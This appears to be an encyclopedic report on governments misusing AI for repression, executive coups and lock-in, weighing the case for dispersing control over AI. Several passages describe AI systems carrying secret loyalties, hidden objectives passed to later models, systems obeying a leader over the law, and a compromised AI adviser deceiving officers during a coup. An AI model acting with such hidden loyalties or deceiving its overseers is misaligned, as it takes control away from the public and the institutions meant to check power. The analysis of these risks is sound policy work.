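# Misuse of AI by governments, and the case for dispersing control over it

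## What state misuse of AI means, and what it means to disperse control

State misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is a government's use of AI to escape the legal and political limits on its power, or to commit grave abuses. The term covers a government already in office, including its military, police and agencies, but not rebels, criminals or foreign invaders. Even a formally legal use can be misuse, because a government with a firm majority in parliament can often pass the law it needs.

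The worry has grown as AI has become able to do more kinds of work. Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse, leak or desert. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's survey for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, covers the problem of a small group gaining power that no one else can check or remove. It describes how AI workforces could let small groups do large things without first persuading thousands of people to help. Many who share the worry want several states, companies and public bodies to share control over AI. Others reply that this would arm more dangerous actors, or leave unelected executives in charge.

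### Repression, executive coups and lock-in

Repression is the most familiar form of state misuse. A government uses AI to watch its citizens, pick out the troublesome ones and deter or punish them, and it can do this without changing the constitution. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a 2026 paper on AI and authoritarian practice, argues that AI does not originate such practices but extends their reach, cuts their cost and makes it harder to tell who is accountable. Software now does much of the collecting and matching of information that once took large numbers of clerks and informers. Its output feeds predictive policing, which lets a regime move against people before they have acted, and people who expect this censor themselves. The paper also points out that police departments across the United States have deployed predictive policing with private partners. Such a programme becomes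 state misuse when the police use it to commit grave abuses, or when the courts and legislators who should restrain them no longer can, but not merely because it is intrusive.

In an executive coup, also called a self-coup, leaders who already hold office seize unlawful or permanent power. 80,000 Hours calls the boundary between ordinary democratic backsliding and an executive coup "blurry and political". For example, a president who ignores one court ruling and later postpones one election may never take a step that everyone recognises as the coup.

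Lock-in means that a political order becomes so stable that later generations cannot change it. An existing regime can achieve it without a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the upheavals that rapid AI progress might bring, suggests that AI could make lock-in possible by sifting vast amounts of data to identify dissenters, and by letting people make binding commitments that last indefinitely. The paper also notes that better surveillance could catch bioterrorists or a group plotting a coup. Since the same technique serves both uses, a definition of misuse has to depend on the purpose and on whether anyone can restrain the user.

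One form of misuse can lead to another, but the remedies differ. A court can order a ministry to stop an unlawful surveillance programme. After an executive coup, the ministry may ignore the order, and after lock-in there may be no institution left that could issue one.

### Scale and irreversibility

Tyrannies have killed enormous numbers of people without AI. The Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, an example that 80,000 Hours uses to show what a small group can do with unchecked power. AI might make such regimes permanent. Strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting. A government run by AI systems could go on applying a dictator's values after the dictator's death. A regime that dominated the whole world would also face no foreign enemy like Vietnam, whose invasion ended Khmer Rouge rule.

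In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between severe but recoverable disasters and permanent ones. One permanent outcome is human disempowerment, in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term course and has no realistic means of regaining it. People might still be alive and even prosperous. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step towards such an outcome needs its own evidence. By that standard, proof that a government has used AI to track protesters is evidence of repression but only weak evidence of lock-in, which depends on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. Hadshar is also cautious. She gives some weight to the common-sense objection to handing the future to a few people, but says the reasoning behind the specific harms feels more brittle.

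### How it differs from rogue AI and from crime

The International AI Safety Report of 2026 sorts the dangers of frontier AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, quotes the report's definition of misuse: "actors deliberately use AI systems to cause harm". This definition covers governments, but the examples that follow it are cyber, chemical, biological and radiological attacks, which people more readily associate with criminals than with governments.

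When AI escapes human control, the system pursues something that its makers and users did not want. State misuse doesn't require such a fault, since human misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe. Research that makes AI more obedient therefore helps against a rogue system but does nothing, by itself, against a ruler who gives monstrous orders. The two dangers still overlap, and an audit for hidden objectives in a model can expose either a fault in training or a conspirator's tampering. 80,000 Hours doubts that anyone can cleanly separate power concentration by humans from power concentration by AI, because many scenarios would contain some of both.

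State misuse of AI differs from criminal misuse because the state enforces the law. Victims of a crime can call the police, but when the police are carrying out the abuse, victims need another body strong enough to stop them, and the government may have classified the evidence. The usual remedy for criminal misuse is to restrict the strongest systems to a few trusted parties. This makes it harder for a terrorist to get help with a bioweapon, but it also gives whoever holds those systems a greater advantage over everyone else.

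### Four layers of control

The phrase "under human control" doesn't specify which humans control the AI. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They stress that control is always relative to somebody and to some level, so one group may be in control while another has lost it in the same situation. For example, an interior ministry could have full control of its AI systems while citizens have no say over the ministry.

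In this report, control over AI has four layers: building the models, using them, commanding the systems those models run, and inspecting or stopping them. One party may hold any layer alone, or many may share it, regardless of how the other three are divided.

Builders train the models and decide what they will refuse to do. A frontier developer is a company or project that trains the most capable models of its time. There are few of them because training is expensive; 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of $480 million for Grok-4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In principle, builders could also give a model a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the person or organization it appears to serve. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives as a proof of concept, but so far these have been basic and easy to detect.

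The use layer concerns who may run a model, and how early. Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable systems. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which an administration secretly approves the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, as a "trusted partner" for the newest models before an election. The Republicans' advantage would come entirely from this access, since nobody in the example builds a new model or tampers with an old one.

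Command belongs to whoever gives orders to deployed systems, such as a general with a fleet of drones or an agency whose software selects people for investigation. The danger here is singular loyalty, where an AI system obeys one person or small group above the law and the institution it serves. A military system would have singular loyalty if its makers had trained it to obey the head of state regardless of the law. Law-following AI is designed instead to refuse illegal orders, including those from officials.

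Inspection covers the power to test a model, examine its use, and halt it. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary inspection scheme. According to *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, developers can give the government access to covered models 30 days before public release. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, determines which models are covered, using a classified benchmarking process. The scheme provides a check on the companies but no outside check on the executive branch, which is also their customer.

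Releasing an open-weight model disperses some layers of control but not others. The developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the model. This spreads use and command very widely, but it does not change who can build the next model, and it leaves no one, including the developer, with a reliable way to stop the copies.

Concentration in one layer can also undermine an arrangement that looks dispersed. In an invented scenario from Hadshar's profile, a council of officials and company executives oversees all American AI development. One company, Apex, has only three of the nine seats, but it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Over several years, its executives steer the major decisions through the advice the other members receive.

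### Separate capability and joint authority

"Dispersing control" can mean two different things. One is separate capability, in which several actors each hold powerful AI and can act alone. If the United States, Japan and Germany each trained and ran a frontier model, and one government used its model against its citizens, the other two could still use theirs without anyone's permission. Building data centres in democracies other than the United States, one of the policies listed by 80,000 Hours, tends toward separate capability.

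Joint authority means that several actors must agree before powerful AI is used. Under one possible law, the defence ministry would hold military AI but could not activate it inside the country until a judge and a parliamentary committee had each entered a separate code.

Under separate capability, a single bad actor can act alone, and the others can only resist. Joint authority lets a single honest keyholder prevent an abuse, but it also lets a stubborn or corrupt one block a legitimate use in an emergency. A country could combine the two arrangements by having several competing developers build AI and requiring joint authority over military command.

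Real proposals often include some elements of joint authority without fully requiring it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The president would still act first and alone, and the other branches could only undo the decision afterwards, which protects less well against an executive that ignores them.

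### Who holds what in late 2026

Companies build the most capable AI models. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, while Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China also develop frontier models.

The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind, and the gap may grow. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K3 a year later, with an intermediate version between them. According to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot's next flagship could slip to the middle of 2027 if the company loses access to computing power abroad, and its rival Z.AI has already missed the planned date for its own. American developers have become better at blocking distillation, which means training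 a model on the answers of a more capable one. The US government can also affect who builds models in China. A US rule in force since 19 November requires licences intended to keep Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres.

Governments mostly do not train frontier models. They can buy, license, restrict or seize.

*License To Model*, a legal commentary published by Mondaq, describes contract terms proposed by the US government that would let it use any AI it buys for all lawful purposes. Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, reports that a directive signed in June 2026 aims to bring the most advanced systems to soldiers and intelligence staff.

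Whether the United States now licenses AI models is in dispute. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, but later that month OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request. Hours afterwards, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The two companies had previously chosen their own early users. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the White House was now making that choice, and a White House official who denied that the government approves releases. Adam Conner's article for the Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner (2026)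 also noted, in *The Many Open Questions*, that the text that might settle the question was still unpublished in mid-October. Both pieces reflect the judgement of a single critic.

The government's power to restrict access to AI models is not in dispute. In June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model the company had released to the public only days before. Mondaq reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and responded by disabling access to the most powerful version. Even the Center for American Progress, a severe critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model, which came under the same controls, may have been legitimate.

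Government seizure of AI companies has so far only been discussed. In Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman says that a government project might be the better way to build human-level AI, but that this does not seem very likely on the current course. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks that focusing on seizure misses how nationalisation usually starts, which is through equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts and control over computing power. By that broad definition, it has already begun. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, India may take a small share in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support, and Gulf states are building AI with sovereign wealth. However, a non-voting stake gives a government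 much less power than a takeover, and Kalash thinks a limited public stake could give the companies legitimacy.

### Four positions

This debate has four positions, and a person can hold more than one. The first is that unchecked government control of AI is itself a catastrophic risk. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes such control in general, but does not base its case on catastrophe. The second, dispersal, is that several parties should share control, through separate capability, joint authority or both. The third, concentration, is that fewer parties should control the most dangerous systems. Its advocates fear offence-dominance, where attacking with a technology is easier or cheaper than defending against it. The fourth is that companies are the greater danger. Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the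 AI Companies* (2026) that the state should take them over.

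## The case that unchecked government control of AI is a catastrophic risk

In the twentieth century, a handful of states killed tens of millions of people, even though their rulers were limited by their dependence on soldiers, officials and taxpayers who could refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could take over the work of those people. A government that no longer needed them might commit abuses that nobody inside the country could stop, and it might stay in power indefinitely. The historical claims rest on good evidence, but the claims about AI are mostly forecasts.

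### A century of killing by states

The political scientist R. J. Rummel made the best-known attempt to count the victims. He coined the word "democide" for the murder of people by a government, whether its own citizens or foreigners, and he left out deaths in battle. In *Death by Government* (1994) he put the toll from 1900 to 1987 at about 169 million. He later raised it to about 262 million, mainly because he came to regard the famine under Mao as deliberate and greatly increased his estimate of deaths under colonial rule.

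Other scholars dispute these totals. Rummel collected published estimates for each regime, set a range and chose a figure within it, so unreliable sources could inflate his results. Tomislav Dulić argued in 2004 that this had happened with Tito's Yugoslavia. Rummel attributed about 62 million deaths to the Soviet Union, while the economist Bryan Caplan gives about 20 million in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), along with 25 million for the Nazis and 65 million for Maoist China. Caplan suspects that the Soviet figure is too low, because scholars could study Nazi crimes freely from 1945 but had to wait until the 1990s to document Soviet ones. The totals also depend on which deaths are counted. Some 30 million of the Chinese deaths came from the famine of the Great Leap Forward, so excluding famine roughly halves the Chinese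 total. Even the lower figures add up to many tens of millions of deaths.

Rummel concluded that governments kill more when fewer people can restrain them. Caplan offers a narrower explanation. He argues that totalitarian regimes needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to turn ordinary people into willing servants of the state. Authoritarian governments without that ambition have been common and durable, and many have provided a reasonable standard of living. Unchecked power therefore makes mass killing possible, but a ruler also needs a reason to do it. If AI made control easy, a regime might even kill less. Caplan accepts that future technology could produce a docile population and a less violent tyranny. The catastrophe would then be the permanent loss of freedom.

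Totalitarian rule also makes other disasters more likely. People who fear their government don't bring it bad news, and one leader's quirks can decide the fate of millions. For example, Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

### Why the worst regimes ended

Caplan concludes that these regimes were not inherently short-lived and could have lasted much longer. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while they were starving millions of people.

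The Soviet and Chinese systems changed because new leaders took over. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping allowed the Chinese to resume fairly normal lives. Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control and the Soviet Union collapsed. In Caplan's view, these states could have gone on as before, but their new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice the lives and wealth this required. Senior officials had seen that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can keep its elite from seeing this by isolating the country, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it then loses access to foreign ideas and falls behind its rivals.

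Stable totalitarianism is totalitarianism that escapes this dilemma and lasts indefinitely. It could come about if no free countries remained for comparison, or if technology solved the succession problem. Caplan imagines brain scans that expose doubters within the party, psychiatric drugs that make people docile, genetic selection for conformity, and life-extension technology that keeps the same leader in place. He does not think better surveillance would prolong such regimes, because they already suppressed the public easily and the threat to them comes from secret sceptics rising through the party.

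By this reasoning, AI-powered cameras would add little to a regime's lifespan, but AI that could govern might add a great deal. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) suggest that coup leaders could hold power indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue their goals. They cite Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), who argue that human-level AI would make it technically feasible to lock in a set of values or institutions. Such a state would run little risk of a reformer like Gorbachev coming to power. AI systems that do research might also help an isolated country keep pace with its rivals. Both possibilities are speculative, but together they would remove the two pressures that Caplan relies on.

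Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more, though he acknowledged the guesswork involved. That is about half a per cent per century if the risk is spread evenly over the first thousand years. His estimate rises to 25 per cent if the number of independent countries falls to one and drops to 0.1 per cent if the number does not fall, so he attributes almost all the danger to political unification. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a probability below 1 per cent, based on a calculation it describes as highly simplified. People who accept such low figures can still take the risk seriously because of the harm involved, and Caplan wonders whether an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction.

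### The people rulers have needed

Large projects and organizations depend on many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. A government likewise needs soldiers to apply force, officials to carry out its decisions and workers to pay for both. Davidson and colleagues argue that this need spreads power through a society, even under a dictator.

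One example of refusal is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973. President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals turned a personnel decision into a national scandal. Refusal often makes an abuse slower, harder and more visible, even when someone else is willing to do the job.

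This check has not always worked. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with very few people. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These small groups succeeded because the rest of the army did not intervene. Coups are rare in mature democracies, which Davidson and colleagues attribute to soldiers staying loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to do the same.

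Established tyrannies have more easily managed their dependence on other people. After Stalin, Caplan notes, the Soviet state kept its population in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. This dependence therefore seems to restrain leaders most when they are seizing power or succeeding a dead leader. It gives people less protection from a regime that already has firm control, so the argument about AI is strongest for countries that still have working checks.

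### How AI could remove the need for them

In a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion, hacking and other skills useful for seizing power. They expect such AI to raise the risk of a coup through singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

A leader has to win the loyalty of human staff and can lose it, but an AI system's developer or buyer can build in loyalty to one person. In one of the paper's scenarios, the military buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers as tension rises with a foreign power. As commander-in-chief, the head of state insists that the robots obey him, and the generals are in a hurry. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but give no clear guidance on which comes first. In some circumstances,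 the robots will therefore carry out illegal orders, including orders that could help him stage a coup, even if he wasn't planning one when the military bought them.

The scenario for the civil service is similar. A popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch, prioritising presidential directives and only minimally checking whether they are legal. Officials resign and the press protests, but the president replaces the staff with AI anyway and the courts allow it. This would remove potential whistleblowers. Cheap AI labour would also let a leader make full use of legal powers that governments often have but rarely use because they lack the people to enforce them, and the leader could direct those powers at opponents.

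Davidson and colleagues expect public scrutiny and pressure for AI systems that follow the law, especially in government, so they do not expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default. But they worry that leaders have an obvious interest in loyal systems and the authority to demand them, and that a war or pandemic would weaken the scrutiny.

An AI system with a secret loyalty would let someone avoid such scrutiny altogether, since it would work much like a human spy. According to the paper, the most likely culprits are executives at AI companies, but senior officials or foreign adversaries could also be responsible. If AI systems came to do most of the work of developing new ones, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach systems used by an army or a ministry. More advanced systems could hide a loyalty far better than today's crude demonstrations, but detection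 will also improve. Whether auditors can find a hidden loyalty depends on whether they have enough access to the systems and tools as good as the developer's.

A few people could gain exclusive access to the strongest AI models even if none of the models is disloyal. This could happen if the number of leading developers shrinks, either because costs rise or because a government merges the projects for national security. It could also happen inside a single project, if staff lose access to the strongest models while a few executives or officials keep it. Davidson and colleagues describe an executive coup without robot soldiers, in which a head of state centralises AI development and becomes the only person with access to superhuman advice on strategy, persuasion and law. His party wins landslide victories. He monitors the population and prosecutes opponents selectively, then stages a cyberattack,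 blames it on a foreign state and claims emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody can stop him.

Each of these conditions makes the others easier to bring about. A head of state with exclusive access to a powerful AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and whether those systems would obey an order to seize the capital. Developers who command an obedient AI workforce could use it to create secret loyalties without telling any human colleague. A secretly loyal system could do its best work only for the person it serves and perform poorly for everyone else, which amounts to exclusive access. The paper combines these conditions in a fictional US government project set in 2030. The project's director replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build hidden loyalty to him into all later systems, including military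 equipment. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director's robots surround the White House. No outside body has the skill to find the tampering, because the government has merged all its AI development into the project.

### Counting the AI workforce

A diagram in *AI-Enabled Coups* shows AI companies able to run the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers by 2030. The estimate starts from computing power. Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, expects that by then the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a powerful AI chip made by Nvidia. Each chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at 40 per cent of capacity the company could perform roughly 10²³ operations per second.

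The next step is to divide this by the computing power of a human brain, which researchers estimate at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Assuming that AI gets as much useful thought out of each operation as a brain does, the result is the number of copies that can each think at human speed. A copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800, so each copy counts as nearly five workers.

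| Operations per second in a human brain | Copies the company could run | Equivalent human workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 billion | 5 billion |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 5 million |

The full range therefore runs from 5 million to 50 billion, and the diagram shows only the top of it. Davidson and colleagues prefer the upper end because they think recent AI progress supports the lower estimates for the brain, and because AI would probably find ways to use computing power more efficiently.

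The choice greatly affects the argument. About 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide. An AI workforce of 5 billion would outnumber them 250 to 1, but one of 5 million would be only a quarter as large. The smaller workforce could still provide a formidable advantage in a single field, such as weapons research, but not overwhelming superiority in every field at once. The calculation also assumes that AI will match human experts by 2030, which is the most disputed point, and it leaves out physical work. A separate estimate in the paper puts the running cost of a humanoid robot at about $18 an hour today, falling below $1 with mass production, but robots that can match people at every task don't yet exist.

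### Money and information

A government could also become unaccountable without a coup. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours, updated in December 2025, describes an economic route and an epistemic one, which concerns what people can know. Hadshar also co-wrote the Forethought paper, so the two works don't independently support the same conclusion.

The economic route begins with taxes, because healthy and contented citizens work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. This gives even a selfish government a reason to look after them. If AI companies came to supply most of the state's revenue, that reason would disappear. Elections might continue, but events could move so fast between them that voters would have little influence. Davidson and colleagues compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live off oil or minerals to become less accountable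 to their people. The comparison suggests a danger but not an inevitable one, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

Epistemic interference means eroding people's ability to understand what is happening and to act together in their own interests. Hadshar illustrates how this could happen with a fictional scenario in which a company called Apex supplies AI advisers to an American oversight council. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause economic collapse and let China overtake the United States. Citizens who ask their own AI assistants, which run on weaker models from the same two companies, are told that the merger serves the national interest. The proposal is quietly dropped. Executives benefit in this story, but a government with the same control over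 advice and news could use the method to make its own power look harmless.

80,000 Hours reports that experts disagree about which route matters most, and is itself most concerned about combinations of them. Wealth buys political influence, political office brings control over information, and a confused public is slow to object to either. 80,000 Hours also points out that seizing one government, even a powerful one, would not put anyone in charge of the world. No country now accounts for more than a quarter of global GDP, so most of the world's resources would remain in other hands.

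### Which governments

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), which separates misuse by small actors, who might build biological or cyber weapons, from misuse by large ones, which could end in global totalitarianism. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most worrying large actor, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies themselves. Those democracies rank above most dictatorships because he gives access to powerful AI as much weight as a record of repression.

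Amodei calls for strict export controls on critical hardware and for legal limits on AI-powered surveillance. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, considers Amodei's remedies, including these, more valuable than his warnings. The call for export controls warrants some caution, because holding back Chinese developers would also help Anthropic commercially. But Amodei had no commercial reason to include companies like his own in his warnings.

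### Where the argument is weakest

Nothing so far shows that many leaders would want to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how common such people are, but think the danger is serious enough to guard against anyway. They add that the most plausible culprit starts out wanting much less than total power, and might also believe that he has to take control to prevent something worse, such as a global catastrophe. The threat therefore extends beyond people who set out to become dictators, but that doesn't show how often someone with the opportunity would attempt a coup.

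The argument also depends on AI that does not yet exist. Davidson and colleagues say that all three of their risk factors require systems far more advanced than those of April 2025. They considered it plausible that AI would surpass human experts within five or ten years, and Amodei regards such AI as imminent. But a 2023 survey of AI researchers produced median dates between 2047 and 2116, depending on how such AI was defined. Proponents reply that safeguards take years to establish and must be in place before a leader can block them. This is a good reason to prepare, but not evidence that the danger is close. Some parts of the argument require less advanced technology. For example, software that helps officials enforce neglected laws against the government's critics would not have to outperform the best human experts.

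Exclusive access requires somebody to gain a long lead and keep it. Caplan doubted in 2008 that this was possible, because modern communications would prevent any country from monopolising an AI breakthrough long enough to subdue the rest. Davidson and colleagues answer that progress could accelerate sharply once AI does its own research. Davidson puts a 40 per cent probability on the first four months of fully automated research producing three years' worth of progress at recent rates. A rival four months behind would then be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT. They acknowledge, however, that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year, and that the number of organisations training the most expensive models has grown from four before 2020 to more than twenty since. The case for a lasting lead therefore rests on a forecast that departs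 from recent trends, unless a government creates the lead by merging its country's developers.

Militaries may automate slowly, because generals have good reasons to distrust a weapon that somebody might turn against them. Davidson and colleagues reply that rivalry between great powers will push armies to adopt AI before it is safe, and that critics of hasty deployment will find it hard to argue that a speculative danger should outweigh an immediate one. Amodei has a similar worry about the AI race as a whole, and Quartz summarises his thesis as the claim that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down.

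The paper's other reply is that plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army. It cites the small forces that carried out earlier coups, but those coups took place in countries where other soldiers were prepared to stand aside. In a mature democracy, a partly automated army would still contain many people who might fight back. The plotters would have to disable or deceive them, and the paper suggests ways to do this, such as using a compromised AI adviser to tell every officer that the coup has already succeeded. So partial automation is dangerous mainly when someone also has a large advantage in hacking or persuasion. A leader who worked through elections, prosecutions and emergency powers could avoid the problem, since he might need the army only to stay in its barracks.

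A further objection is that developers could build AI to obey the law. Davidson and colleagues support this, along with other safeguards, but doubt it would be enough. Laws can be unclear, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what is legal. A leader could feed a system false information about events, or search for a loophole that a human officer would reject. Somebody also has to decide how the system should interpret ambiguous rules. Following the intentions of the people who wrote its instructions would give them enormous power, while always deferring to a committee could allow the committee to stage a coup.

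These difficulties do not show that AI would be a worse guardian than people. People carried out all 200 of those coups. A machine that reliably refused illegal orders would be a stronger check than an army whose members might be ambitious or afraid, so replacing soldiers with such machines could make coups less likely. The machines would offer less protection against a leader who removes the limits on his power one at a time and by legal means, as leaders in Venezuela, Hungary and Poland have done to varying degrees.

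## The case for dispersing control

Someone has to write and enforce every safeguard against an abusive government, and people who favour dispersal doubt that anyone can reliably choose the right party for this in advance. An honest government may lose the next election, a careful company may get new owners, and either can make a serious mistake in good faith. If several parties hold powerful AI, citizens don't have to guess which will stay decent, because the others can resist any that becomes abusive. Several centres of control can also merge later if an emergency requires it, but a sole holder of power may never give it up.

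People reach this conclusion for different reasons, and the policies they favor can conflict. A constitutional lawyer might want a court to be able to shut down a dangerous model. But if a company has published the model's parameters, as supporters of open-weight AI would like, a court can't recall the copies.

### Rival powers

The constitutional argument goes back to *Federalist No. 51*, a 1788 essay, usually attributed to James Madison, that defended the proposed US Constitution. Madison did not expect officials to restrain themselves. He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", meaning that each branch of government needs the legal means to resist the others, and its members need personal reasons to use them.

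In the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers draws on this tradition and on Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who visited America in the 1830s. Tocqueville admired the country's many overlapping associations because none of them ruled a person's whole life and a citizen could appeal from one to another. In Chalmers's view, freedom is compatible with large powers as long as they answer to more than one authority. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also thinks in terms of balance. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*, he identifies the state, corporations and uncontrolled civil society as three centres of power. He says people value the progress each brings but fear any of them becoming too strong.

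Having rivals may also keep a powerful person decent. Most people behave well partly because they depend on others, who can criticise them or refuse to cooperate. A leader with a decisive advantage in AI would no longer need other people, and could come to regard terrible acts as necessary for safety. Organisations face the same danger, and a project that seems likely to gain enormous power will attract people who want power. Even if the project treated everyone kindly, they would live at its mercy, much as a slave does under a benevolent master, and would lack what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls freedom as non-domination.

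This argument mainly favours joint authority over command and inspection. Courts, legislatures and regional governments would need real power over the executive's AI systems, and their own expertise to use it. The argument also counts against merging a country's AI developers into one project. Two or three projects would be better, but they could collude, and power would still be concentrated. Licensing one project's model to many sellers would not be enough, since whoever grants the licences could withdraw them. An international coalition would be more legitimate than a single government, but if AI advanced quickly, it might have to act before it could win public consent.

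### Finding and fixing mistakes

A central planner can consider how each local decision affects all the others, but doing this well requires knowledge that is scattered among millions of people, much of which they can't easily pass on. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this objection to central economic planning, and supporters of dispersal apply it to AI. The Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* asks how AI can serve people whose needs and purposes nobody can fully know in advance. It favours an order that emerges from many separate decisions, as in markets and science, over one that a central authority designs.

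Chalmers gives the example of oncologists, who learn where an AI tool helps and where it fails by using it with patients. A central regulator therefore cannot collect this knowledge before the tool is in use. He also cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who argued that cities, regions and countries should cut carbon emissions in parallel instead of waiting for a global treaty. They would try different policies and learn from the results, and local voters could see whether their own leaders had kept their promises.

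Central bodies can also spread their mistakes widely. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, blames centralised authority over information for the World Health Organization's years-long failure to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. He adds that research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic, but nobody has established that.

For policy, this means letting professional bodies and regulators try different rules, and keeping several AI developers in business. It disperses the use and inspection of AI more than command over it. The centres have to be independent of one another, because ten agencies that rely on the same model could all make the same mistake. They also have to survive their mistakes to learn from them, which is why critics worry about technologies that favour attack over defence.

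### Open models

Supporters of open-weight models want the public to be able to run and study powerful AI without a company's permission. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, gave an early statement of this view in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that strict licensing of models and surveillance of their development would probably fail or backfire. Licensing keeps models from law-abiding people, but not from organisations that can afford to train them or are willing to steal them. Howard warned that such groups could become more powerful than any state, and that large differences in power have historically led to violence and the subjugation of whole societies.

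Howard's prediction assumes that restricted models would be far better than anything the public could use. That has not been true so far, as the best open-weight models are only some months behind. If the gap grew, his argument would be stronger, but so would the worry about what criminals could do with an open model that caught up.

More recent defenders differ on how open the most capable models should be. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, wants even these models to be open. He fears a "digital feudalism" in which people cannot properly inspect, adapt or control the services they rely on. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but objects to a handful of private companies deciding who may work at the frontier.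 He proposes a research commons with enough money to compete, rather than openness at all costs. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, also refuse to choose between a few dominant laboratories and powerful open models without adequate safety oversight.

Publishing a model's weights lets more people use and command it, and lets outsiders inspect it in ways its developer might not allow. Konwinski's commons would also spread the work of building models, but somebody would have to pay for it. If the government paid, the researchers would depend on the institution they might one day need to resist.

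Open weights also help governments. A police force can run a published model on its own computers, where no company can monitor its use or cut off access. Openness therefore protects citizens only to the extent that they gain more from it than the state does.

### Defence without a guardian

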